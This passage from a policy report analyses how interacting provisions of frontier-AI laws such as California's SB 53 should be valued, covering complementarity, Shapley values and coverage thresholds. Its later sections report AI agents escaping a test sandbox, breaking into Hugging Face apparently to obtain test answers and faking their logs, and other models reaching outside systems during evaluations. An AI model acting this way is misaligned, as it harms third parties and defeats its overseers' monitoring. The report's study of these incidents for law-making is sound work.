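Two provisions are complements when each reduces risk more if the law also contains the other. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, use the idea to explain why attempts to copy single Japanese business practices in other countries had so often failed. They argue that the practices made one another more effective, so a company that borrowed one of them got little of the benefit. Their essay is an interpretation of Japan's success, not a formal model of it, but the definition behind it is exact. For two provisions A and B, it requires that whatever else the law contains,

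gain from adding A when B is present ≥ gain from adding A when B is absent

with a strictly larger gain in at least some cases. The definition doesn't need quantities that can vary smoothly, which suits clauses that a text either has or lacks, and Milgrom and Roberts mention government policies as one of the things it can describe. The relation is symmetric, so if an audit makes a testing duty more valuable, the testing duty makes the audit more valuable by the same amount. And if all the provisions in a law are complements, the law achieves at least as much as the sum of what each would achieve alone.

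Milgrom and Roberts add that adopting only part of a good system can be worse than adopting none of it. This could be true of a law that requires audits but has no rules on the auditor's independence. Auditors might issue clean reports and so reassure a regulator that would otherwise have done its own checks.

Other provisions are substitutes, meaning each is worth less when the other is present. The testing and reporting duties in the earlier three-step chain were substitutes, because testing left fewer incidents for a faster response to contain. Two ways of detecting the same violation are usually substitutes too. Suppose auditors discover half of all skipped safety tests and whistleblowers independently reveal 40%. Together they reveal 70%, not 90%, so an amendment that deletes whistleblower protection lowers detection by 20 percentage points if the audits stay and by 40 if they have already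 been removed.

### Enforcement as a multiplier

Audits and penalties are probably the most important complements in a frontier-model law. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper set of tests costs a developer $2 million and the fine for skipping it is $10 million. The developer will pay the fine only if the regulator finds out and then wins a case. A company that cared only about money would run the tests if the fine multiplied by both probabilities exceeded $2 million.

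| | Regulator can rarely sue (wins a penalty 10% of the time) | Regulator can sue freely (wins 50% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| No audit (regulator learns of 10% of skipped tests) | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |
| Audit (regulator learns of 50%) | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |

The company tests only in the bottom right-hand cell. With only an audit or only a usable power to sue, it is better off skipping the tests. Real companies also worry about their reputation and their staff, so their behaviour would change less abruptly than this.

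If the regulator can't act at all, the expected fine is zero however much the auditor discovers. The late amendment to SB 1047 on the attorney general's power to sue could have had an effect close to this. If a report had shown that a developer skipped its tests, the attorney general would have had to wait until harm was imminent before suing. The amendment didn't change the testing duty, but it gave developers less reason to obey it.

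The same attorney general and courts usually enforce the duties to test, report incidents and guard model files, using the same fines. A cut in enforcement therefore reduces the effect of all these duties, so the enforcement factor (e) multiplies them instead of having its own weight. The factor is rarely zero, even in a law with no penalties, because some companies comply simply because the law requires it.

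### A law with three provisions

For example, a law may contain a testing duty T, an independent audit A and an enforcement power E. The values below are illustrative and in units of risk reduction.

| Provisions in the law | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A alone, E alone, or A with E | 0 |
| T alone | 2 |
| T with A | 4 |
| T with E | 5 |
| T, A and E | 10 |

Without a testing duty, the auditor has nothing to check and the prosecutor has nothing to enforce, so A and E reduce no risk. T alone reduces risk a little, because some developers comply anyway. A adds 2 when only T is present and 5 when both T and E are, so the three provisions are complements.

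One way to value a provision is to remove it from the full law and measure the loss. Removing T loses all 10 units, removing A loses 5 and removing E loses 6. These losses add up to 21, more than twice what the law is worth.

The excess comes from counting joint effects more than once. Of the 10 units, T provides 2 alone, T and A together provide another 2, T and E together provide 3, and the last 3 require all three provisions. Removing any one provision destroys those last 3 units, so adding up the losses from the three removals counts them three times. It also counts each of the two paired effects twice. The sum is 2 + (2 × 2) + (2 × 3) + (3 × 3) = 21.

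In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) shows the same double counting among charitable donors. In one scenario, two donors together achieve 15 units of good, and neither would have achieved any without the other. Each can claim to have made a difference of 15, so their claims add up to 30.

Adding each provision on its own to an empty law errs in the opposite direction. The gains are 2, 0 and 0, which miss 8 of the 10 units. If the facilitator of an expert panel asks for swings from an empty law, experts who believe every number in the table will give testing all of the weight. If the facilitator asks what removing each provision from the full law would lose, the same experts will give testing 48%, audits 24% and enforcement 29%. The two sets of answers look like a serious disagreement about audits, though the experts' beliefs haven't changed.

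### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a joint result among its contributors. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as the amount the player adds, on average, to a group that forms in random order. To value provisions this way, an analyst lists every order in which a legislature could add them, records how much each one reduces risk when it is added, and averages the results for each provision.

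| Order of adding | T adds | A adds | E adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, A, E | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| T, E, A | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| A, T, E | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| A, E, T | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| E, T, A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| E, A, T | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The averages add up to 10, the value of the whole law. This is the only method that meets all four of these conditions: the values add up to the total, contributors with interchangeable roles get the same value, a contributor that never adds anything to any group gets nothing, and a contributor's value in two combined problems is the sum of its values in each. The method amounts to splitting each joint effect equally among the provisions that produce it. T, for example, gets its own 2 units, half of the 2 it shares with A, half of the 3 it shares with E, and a third of the 3 that all three produce together.

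Using these averages as the weights in the additive formula can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose amendments delete A and E and leave T untouched. In the table, T alone provides 2 of the 10 units, so 20% of the protection survives. The Shapley weights give 55%, because they assign T 5.5 units. That is further off than the 33% from simply counting provisions.

The error arises because most of T's 5.5 units are its share of effects that needed an audit, a power to sue, or both. Deleting the others destroys those effects, including the part credited to T. Shapley values divide the credit for a law that exists in full, and they don't show what part of the law could do without the rest. To find R, the analyst has to value the surviving provisions as a set:

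R = value of the surviving set ÷ value of the baseline set

Provisions that substitute for each other cause a different error. In another of Shapley's examples, a pair of gloves sells for $1 and an odd glove is worthless. If two people each have a right glove and a third has a left glove, the Shapley values are about $0.17 for each right glove and $0.67 for the left one. Similarly, a law might have two provisions that each reveal every violation and one power to punish. Deleting one detection provision would not weaken the law, but subtracting its Shapley value would give a 17% loss. Deleting both would make the law useless, but subtracting their Shapley values would leave two-thirds of its value. An analyst who tested each deletion separately would conclude that neither detection provision matters.

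Valuing sets of provisions takes more work than valuing provisions one at a time. Three provisions form eight sets, and ten form 1,024, which is far too many to put to an expert panel. But calculating R requires values for only two sets, the baseline text and the final text. An analyst needs values for all the sets only if they also want to divide the credit among the provisions.

### Why the blame depends on the order

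People often want to know which amendment weakened a law the most. In the three-provision law, deleting both the audit and the enforcement power removes 8 of the 10 units of risk reduction, but how much of that loss is due to each deletion depends on which came first.

| Order of deletion | Loss when the audit goes | Loss when enforcement goes |
|---|---|---|
| Audit first | 5 | 3 |
| Enforcement first | 2 | 6 |

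Suppose a committee deletes the audit and a governor later insists on dropping the enforcement power. The governor's staff can say the committee did most of the harm, 5 units against 3. The committee's chair can reply that the audit would have been worth only 2 units in the law the governor was willing to sign. Both are right about the numbers, and more evidence about audits would not settle the argument.

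If someone needs a single split, averaging over the two orders gives 3.5 units to the audit's deletion and 4.5 to the loss of enforcement. These are the Shapley values of the amendments. They differ from the earlier Shapley values of 2 and 2.5 because they divide the loss instead of the value of the original law.

The split is also a poor guide to what a supporter of the law should do next. With only T left, restoring enforcement would gain 3 units, restoring the audit would gain 2, and restoring both would gain 8. A campaigner who could win back only one provision should choose enforcement, and one with a real chance of winning back both should be willing to put far more effort into the pair than the separate gains would justify.

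### Policy combinations in other fields

The numbers in the three-provision law are assumptions, and real policies may not interact this strongly. Testing for complementarity requires comparing four groups: one with neither policy, two with one policy each, and one with both.

*Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2019) reports a two-year experiment in Tanzanian schools that tested grants to schools and incentives for teachers, separately and together. The grants alone had no effect on pupils' test scores, and the evidence that incentives alone helped was weak. Providing both raised scores significantly, by more than the sum of the separate effects. Similarly, an AI law that funds a testing agency could have little effect if it gives developers no reason to cooperate with the agency.

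A literacy programme in Uganda is a closer parallel to a bill that loses a few clauses. In *Making the Grade*, Kerwin and Thornton (2021) ran a randomised trial of teaching children to read in their mother tongue. According to the paper's 2019 draft, the full programme cost about $20 per pupil a year, and a cheaper version left out the most expensive materials and passed training down to teachers through a cascade. The full programme raised reading scores by 0.64 standard deviations. The cheaper version produced no statistically significant gain in reading, and its pupils scored 0.33 standard deviations lower on advanced writing than pupils who got no programme.

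Kerwin and Thornton think missing complementary inputs may explain the result. Alternatively, they suggest, the programme may make teaching worse before it makes it better, and the cheaper version may not have got past the first stage.

In the largest study of policy combinations, *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) examined about 1,500 climate policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. They first searched statistically for sudden falls in carbon dioxide emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport that similar countries did not share and that economic growth, population and weather did not explain. They found 69 such falls, averaging 19%. They then checked which policies each country had introduced or tightened within two years of the fall, and found at least one for 63 of them.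 About 70% of those 63 falls coincided with two or more policies.

Most types of policy were associated with larger falls in emissions when they were part of a mix. In buildings, for example, emissions fell by about 32% when a ban on fossil-fuel heating was part of a mix, and by about 13% when the ban was the only policy. Labels and cuts in fossil-fuel subsidies were associated with large falls only in mixes. Taxation was the exception, doing about as well alone, or better. Stechemesser and colleagues therefore suggest that, in most cases, a price on emissions makes the other instruments effective. Unlike the enforcement power in the three-provision law, a tax can change behaviour with no other rule in force.

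The 32% fall came from the whole mix, and the other policies might have delivered the remaining 19 points by themselves, so the result doesn't rule out simple addition. The study has no group with the other policies and no ban, which a design like the Tanzanian experiment's would have supplied. Stechemesser and colleagues call the comparison suggestive, and they can't rule out that one policy dominates a mix or that another weakens it. Some economists argue that overlapping climate policies achieve no more than a single good one, and the study doesn't settle that dispute. In *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025), the OECD, whose database the team used, omits this caution and concludes that mixes are more effective than stand-alone policies.

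The method also detects only large falls, of at least 4.5% to 13%. A mix that failed would not appear in the comparison, so the study can't show how often combining policies works. And countries that adopt several policies at once may simply be trying harder.

These results need even more caution when applied to AI laws. Emissions can be measured every year in every country, while AI catastrophes are rare or absent and only a few frontier-model laws exist. The combinations that worked also varied between sectors and between richer and poorer countries, so a mix that reduces emissions in one setting is not a reliable guide even to climate policy in another. The studies support the claim that interactions can be large, but they can't be used to estimate the interaction between audits and enforcement in California.

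Whether researchers find complementarity may also depend on their method. Ennen and Richter reviewed studies of complementarity in organisations from 1988 to 2008 and found that a study's method partly determined whether it detected any, according to the abstract in Organizations and Markets' *Ennen and Richter on Complementarity* (2010). Simulation can't yet show whether the duties in an AI law complement each other. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models predict the effects of AI policies, using 679 cases that people annotated from public records. It scores predictions of whether a measure passes, whom it affects and whether each of those groups gains or loses. It doesn't score predictions of the size of any effect, which an analyst would need to tell whether two duties have a larger effect together than separately.

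### A working formula

Since nobody has measured these interactions for AI laws, the case studies later in the report use a formula that keeps the largest one and ignores the others. The value V of a text is

V = c × e × sum of (w × a)

and the retained value is

R = V of the final text ÷ V of the baseline text

Here w is the weight of each duty, which depends on the assumed threat, and a is the duty's strength score in that text. The coverage factor c is the share of the relevant risk that the law reaches, and the next section explains how to estimate it. Both c and e multiply the whole sum, so a law with excellent duties is worth little if it reaches few developers or if nobody enforces it.

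Consider an illustrative law with five duties, and set c, e and every strength score to 1 in the baseline text. Amendments delete the audit duty, which has a weight of 0.2, and narrow the definitions so that c falls to 0.8. They also weaken the attorney general's powers, so that e falls to 0.5. Then

R = 0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.32

Four of the five duties survive, so counting duties gives 0.8. Restoring either the audit duty or the definitions would raise R only to 0.40, while restoring the enforcement powers would raise it to 0.64. As in the three-provision law, how much one change lowers R depends on the others. Deleting the audit duty lowers R by 0.20 if it is the first change and by 0.08 if it is the last.

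Because R is a ratio, only the relative change in c and e matters. An analyst who believes prosecutors would have achieved 60% of the baseline text's potential, and would achieve 30% under the final text, gets the same R as one who puts the figures at 100% and 50%. This helps because people who know the courts can judge whether an amendment halves the threat of a lawsuit more easily than they can judge how large the threat was.

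The formula reproduces much of the three-provision example. If T and A each have a weight of 0.5, e is 1 with the enforcement power and 0.4 without it, and the results are multiplied by 10, the formula gives 10 for the full law, 5 for T with E, 4 for T with A and 2 for T alone, as in the table. But it overstates the value of an audit that survives without the testing duty, giving 5 for A with E when the true value is 0. The analyst can correct this by setting the audit's strength score to zero if the later text deletes the duty the audit was meant to check, even if the audit clause is unchanged.

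Other interactions among duties are harder to correct. If two duties are substitutes, the formula overstates the loss from deleting one. This happened with the reporting duty in the three-step chain, where the formula gave 0.71 and the causal model gave 0.83. If two duties are complements and the weights come from judging each alone, the formula understates the loss. As a check, the analyst can also ask the expert panel how much of the full law's effect the surviving provisions would achieve together. If the answers are far from the formula's R, the experts should say which duties they think depend on each other, and the analyst should value those duties as a group.

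Using a single enforcement factor is also a simplification. A regulator can easily see that a company missed a 15-day reporting deadline, but it can hardly tell whether the company managed the risks of using a model internally. Weaker enforcement will therefore hurt some duties more than others. Where the difference is large, each duty should have its own e inside the sum:

V = c × sum of (w × a × e)

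Suppose two duties have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and an amendment cuts e from 1 to 0.9 for the first and from 1 to 0.2 for the second. R is then 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. Using the average factor, 0.55, for both duties would give an R of 0.55. An analyst should use separate factors only when some evidence supports the difference, because each one is another number to guess.

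## Coverage thresholds and definitions

A testing duty doesn't reduce the risk from a model whose developer the law doesn't cover. An amendment to the definitions that halves the coverage factor c therefore removes as much risk reduction as deleting duties that hold half of the law's total weight, even if the wording of every duty stays the same.

### Estimating the coverage factor

1. Fix the threat and the period.
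2. List the sources of that risk by developer and kind of model. Include unreleased models and a row for developers that nobody has identified yet.
3. Ask a panel to divide 100% of the risk among the rows.
4. Check each row against the definition and add up the shares that fall inside it.

A row's share of the risk depends on how much the model could help cause the harm, how many people can get access to it and how well its developer guards it, so it isn't the same as the row's share of the market. For example, a small company that lets anyone download its model may deserve a larger share of the risk than its sales suggest.

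The example below concerns AI-assisted cyberattacks over five years. All of the companies and figures are illustrative assumptions.

| Source of risk | Training computation (operations) | Training cost | Developer's revenue | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, released models | 5 × 10^26 | $600 million | $30 billion | 40% |
| Company A, models in testing or internal use | 10^27 | $1 billion | $30 billion | 25% |
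| Company B, a well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | $150 million | 15% |
| Company C, an efficient developer | 3 × 10^25 | $30 million | $2 billion | 10% |
| Company D, which copies skills from a larger model | 10^24 | $1 million | $5 million | 4% |
| Developers not yet identified | unknown | unknown | unknown | 6% |

Each possible definition gives a different c. The last row counts as outside all of them.

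| Definition | Sources inside | c (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | A, B, C | 0.90 |
| More than 10^26 operations | A, B | 0.80 |
| Training cost above $100 million | A, B | 0.80 |
| More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $100 million | A, B | 0.80 |
| More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | A | 0.65 |
| As above, released models only | A, in part | 0.40 |

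In a hypothetical example, raising the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million lowers c, the share of risk covered, from 0.80 to 0.65. If nothing else in the law changes, the retained value R is 0.65 ÷ 0.80, or 0.81. California's legislature raised SB 53's revenue line by this amount in 2025, but the real shares of risk may be very different.

Almost all of the uncertainty in that 0.81 comes from Company B. If the panel gave B 5% of the risk and moved the other ten points to Company A, R would be 0.94. Counting all the unidentified developers as inside both definitions would only raise R to 0.83. An analyst comparing two texts should therefore spend the panel's time on the companies that one definition includes and the other leaves out.

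One c for the whole law is sometimes too crude. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but only those with revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework. Company B would have to report incidents but not publish a framework. In such cases, each duty can have its own c inside the sum, as with the enforcement factor. If incident reporting has a weight of 0.2 and keeps a c of 0.80, while c for the other duties falls to 0.65, R is (0.16 + 0.52) ÷ 0.80, or 0.85.

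### What each kind of threshold leaves out

Lawmakers want a test that a company can apply to itself before training and that an outsider can check. Danger isn't easy to measure, so the laws use stand-ins for it.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation above 10^25 operations | EU AI Act, as a presumption of "systemic risk" | Capable models that took less computation; models distilled from larger ones |
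| Training computation above 10^26 operations | SB 53 | The same, but larger |
| Training cost above $100 million | SB 1047 | Cheap capable models, and more of them as prices fall |
| Developer revenue above $500 million | SB 53's heaviest duties | Capable developers with little to sell |
| Release to outside users | SB 53's transparency reports | Models in training, testing or internal use |

The 166 experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* in autumn 2024 disagreed about using training computation as a threshold. Some liked it because it is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it. Others thought companies could game it and that it would soon stop working. They widely agreed that computation alone is not enough to decide whether a system is unacceptably risky.

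Later events partly support the doubters. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model whose final training run cost about $5.6 million by the company's account, excluding earlier experiments. Outside estimates put that run at roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's. The research institute Epoch AI estimated later that year that OpenAI had probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than the less capable GPT-4.5. More computation still tends to produce better models, and the companies that spend the most are mostly at the frontier. But the relation is loose enough that a threshold of 10^26 will miss some models that matter.

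Distillation loosens the link between a model's capability and the computation used to train it. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the skill for a fraction of the computation. One of the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 32 billion parameters, solved about 73% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest, while R1 itself solved about 80%. The enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts computation from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. It doesn't mention the computation used to train a larger model whose outputs the developer used as training data.

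A cost threshold has the same gaps, and its coverage also shifts as the price of computation changes. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, raised this objection to SB 53, and the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, reproduces it. The association also argued that a $100 million threshold could cover harmless systems and miss smaller models that pose real risks. Its letter was out of date, since SB 53 by then used computation and revenue thresholds, but this second argument applies to those too.

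Revenue is the weakest indicator of danger among the thresholds. It works well for its purpose, which is to spare small companies, but it also spares a company that has raised billions and sold nothing, as Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had done by 2025. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't escape by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. But it uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grows very fast can go up to a year without the heavier duties. The legislature acknowledged in one of the bill's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

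Release is a poor trigger if the danger starts earlier. SB 53's transparency report is due when a company deploys a model, and giving an outsider access mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. Other parts of the law do cover unreleased models, including the safety framework and regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The wording also leaves a smaller gap. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but a "frontier model" is one that "was trained" with that much computing power, so a model halfway through its run arguably isn't one yet.

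A law's coverage depends on how it combines its thresholds as much as on where it sets them. Adding a condition with "and" can only lower c, and adding an alternative with "or" can only raise it. A rule that covered models above 10^26 operations *or* with a listed dangerous capability would bring in Company C and perhaps Company D. The Chamber of Progress wanted a capability test instead of a cost threshold. But the developer usually has to run that test, and the surveyed experts expected companies to underestimate risks to stay below a threshold.

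### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best test so far of a definition in an AI law concerns which events the law covers rather than which companies. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. AI agents running on those models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

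OpenAI is well above every threshold in SB 53. Even so, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53's 15-day reporting duty applies only to a "critical safety incident", a term with four categories. The table compares the enacted wording with the July 8, 2025 version, which is taken from *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month.

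| Category | Text of July 8, 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model files, or tampering with them | Any case | Only if it "results in death or bodily injury" |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same, with the first figure cut to 50 |
| Loss of control of a model | Causing death, bodily injury, "or damage to rights in money or property" | "causing death or bodily injury" |
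| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Outside a test designed to elicit this | Also in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three categories. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines each element of the fourth category and finds it "far from clear" that the event qualifies.

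The first element is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, investigators from METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so this element now looks much easier to meet. Snow spoke before that report came out.

The second element is the exception for tests. The law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exception when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the event arguably meets this element too.

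Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to satisfy, because the harm was limited and far from mass injury. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the intrusion involved both. It fell short only in scale, as a near miss does by definition. A court might accept that argument, but a company deciding within 15 days whether to report itself has little reason to.

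The intrusion was not reportable because the loss-of-control category was limited to death or bodily injury and the deception category had a catastrophic-risk condition. The July 8, 2025 version of the bill had neither restriction. Under that version, the intrusion would probably have been reportable as a loss of control that damaged property, since it imposed real costs on Hugging Face. After METR's findings, it would probably have qualified as deception as well.

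The harm and deception conditions were both in the bill by September 5. That month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 changes made since its July vote, one of which limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *California SB 53*, shows only two amended versions after the one that followed the July vote, dated September 2 and September 5. The harm condition therefore entered the bill in the last 11 days before the Senate's final vote. The committee's list has no separate entry for the new deception condition, so anyone who counted changes from that list would have missed it.

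According to Arnold and Llerena, New York and Illinois define the term as California does, so the same gap exists in all three states. California's act also has a second definition for whistleblower protection, in Labor Code section 1107, which still counts theft of model files that causes only loss of property.

An analyst can measure the loss by treating event coverage as part of c for the reporting duty alone. Leaving the strength score unchanged avoids counting the same loss twice. If, for illustration, the July wording would have caught 60% of the events worth knowing about and the enacted wording catches 10%, the reporting duty keeps a sixth of its value. If that duty has a weight of 0.20, the law as a whole loses about 17 points, even though the duty, the deadline and the agency that receives the reports are all still in the text.

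The 10% may be too high. Mission Local lists several other intrusions by AI agents that came to light in 2026, at Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI, and SB 53 covered none of them. But the list is short, and it is biased because it includes only events that became public. A panel could get a better estimate by describing 20 or 30 plausible incidents, including near misses, and checking each against both texts.

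The intrusion is weak evidence that a wider reporting duty would have sped anything up, since OpenAI went public well within the 15 days. Earlier events are better evidence. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May, and Reuters has linked its agents to the hijacking of a German website that month. If the law had required a report of that incident, the state might have known about the problem weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

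### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Its leaders had opposed SB 1047. OpenAI made the request in a LinkedIn post, which Engadget quotes in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

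The proposal would deal with the timing problem, since it covers models before release. But as Constantin notes, its idea of a serious incident is narrow, covering only conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face intrusion almost exactly, but it leaves out an agent that escapes its test environment and harms no outsider, an agent that falsifies its logs, and the theft of a model's files. The passage Engadget quotes would also require monitoring, not reports to the state. An analyst scoring the proposal as an amendment would raise the event coverage of the reporting duty only if the final wording made the monitored events reportable.

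State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. He was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in that answer.

### The case for narrow definitions

A narrow definition of coverage can be reasonable, because a duty that reaches small companies costs them proportionally more than it costs large ones, and they may contribute little to the risk. The committee added the $100 million revenue threshold for this reason in July 2025. In the worked example, many legislators would reasonably decline to cover Company D, because adding its 4 points of coverage would put a company with $5 million in revenue under the same obligations as one with $30 billion.

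Companies also need to know in advance whether the law applies to them. The Chamber of Progress complained that SB 53's concept of catastrophic risk was vague and left room for subjective interpretation by regulators and whistleblowers. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't support the September 2025 amendments as a whole. Although "death or bodily injury" is narrow and clear, "materially increased catastrophic risk" is narrow but unclear, and the only category without a harm requirement now depends on it. Arnold and Llerena add that nobody can judge whether this condition is met without information that the report is supposed to supply.

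The last worry is that trivial reports would bury the serious ones. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave some idea of the numbers when he sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

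If a dozen developers each reported 80 incidents a year (an illustrative assumption, and probably a high one), the state would receive 960 reports, fewer than 20 a week. When an earlier version of the bill sent the reports to the Department of Justice, the department estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year to handle them and enforce the law. Even an office that small could sort 20 reports a week, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the event involved internal use. The argument that the state would be flooded with reports would be much stronger if each report had to be a full investigation.

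Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce the burden further. A developer could send a brief notice first and the details after it has dealt with the problem, or report less urgent events periodically in anonymous batches. The law could keep its narrow categories for the most demanding disclosures and use wider ones for the brief notice. Arnold and Llerena would also let an agency adjust the categories by regulation, since some kinds of event will stop being informative once everyone understands them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, likewise concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

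A wide definition could still backfire if every report invited a lawsuit, because a company that looks less hard for incidents has fewer to report. Arnold and Llerena raise a similar problem with duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and they want minimum requirements for the assessments. The narrow definition didn't protect OpenAI from being sued. Bonta's suit relies on the state's law on unfair competition and public nuisance, and he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. But he sued four months after the intrusion, and a reporting duty is meant to tell the state before the damage happens.

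## How the weights depend on the assumed threat

A duty to test AI models before release reduces risk a lot if the danger comes from people who use the released model. It does much less if the danger comes from what the model does on the developer's own computers, perhaps months before anyone outside can use it. Before weighting any duty, an analyst therefore has to choose a threat model, which is an account of who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and at what stage of a model's life.

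### Four threats and their steps

Misuse after release is the threat behind most arguments about frontier-model laws. A developer trains a model that could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and releases it without noticing the ability or without adequate safeguards. Someone bypasses the safeguards, the model helps them overcome an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them, and the attack causes harm before anyone contains it. Developers' own tests already show early signs of this. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found that two of its models had, in some test settings, knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Testing affects the release decision, which is the last step the developer fully controls. Rules about the company's internal use of the model don't reduce this threat.

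Incident reporting deserves slightly more weight for cyber misuse than for biological misuse. Criminals repeat a cyberattack that works, so a report on the first attack can protect later victims. A biological attack might happen only once, and a report 15 days later would not help much.

Harm can also start inside the developer. The company gives a capable model access to tools and networks for staff use or testing, and the model does something harmful, either because it has goals its developer didn't intend or because it takes its assigned task too far. Nobody notices in time, and the damage spreads to outside systems or to the company's next models. Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which NDTV reported in February 2026, considered a version of this in which a model that writes a lot of critical code inserts security flaws into it. The company put the overall risk at "very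 low but not negligible". Controls on internal use act on most of these steps, while a test required at release happens after them.

In the third threat model, theft, an intruder or a dishonest employee copies the model's files and runs the model without its safeguards. Security is almost the only duty that can prevent this. Testing may help the company decide which models to guard best, but the thief can run the model without any safeguards the company adds as a result. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) describes a milder case that may have happened in April 2026, when Anthropic investigated a report that an unauthorised group had used its restricted Mythos model through a supplier's systems. The case is milder because a company can cut off that kind of access but can't recall a copied file.

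Racing between developers does harm only through the other three threats. Each company fears that a rival will release first, so it shortens its tests and postpones its safeguards, which makes every step in those threats more likely to go wrong. A legal minimum for testing helps because it stops the companies it covers from gaining time by testing less. Requiring each company to follow a framework it writes itself helps much less, because a company in a hurry can write a weak one.

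| Duty | Misuse after release | Harm inside the developer | Theft of model files | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Finds the ability before outsiders can use it | Very little | Very little | Sets a common minimum, if the law specifies one |
| Independent audit | Finds skipped tests | Checks isolation and monitoring | Checks security | Assures each company that its rivals comply |
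| Incident reporting | Limits repeat attacks | Warns other developers of a shared fault | Warns possible victims, but can't recover the files | Spares a company from being the only one to disclose |
| Security and internal-use controls | Closes the route through theft | Limits what the model can reach, and helps staff to notice | Prevents the theft | Sets a common minimum |
| Whistleblowing and disclosure | Reveals skipped tests | Reveals what the company hid | Very little | Shows who is cutting corners |

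### The 2026 incidents during testing

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, other developers found that their own models had also reached outside organisations during tests. Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and reported on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, with the earliest incident in April. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Two of the organisations did not notice until Anthropic contacted them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

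That search missed some records. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, and described a wider scan of about 481 million records that found nothing else as serious.

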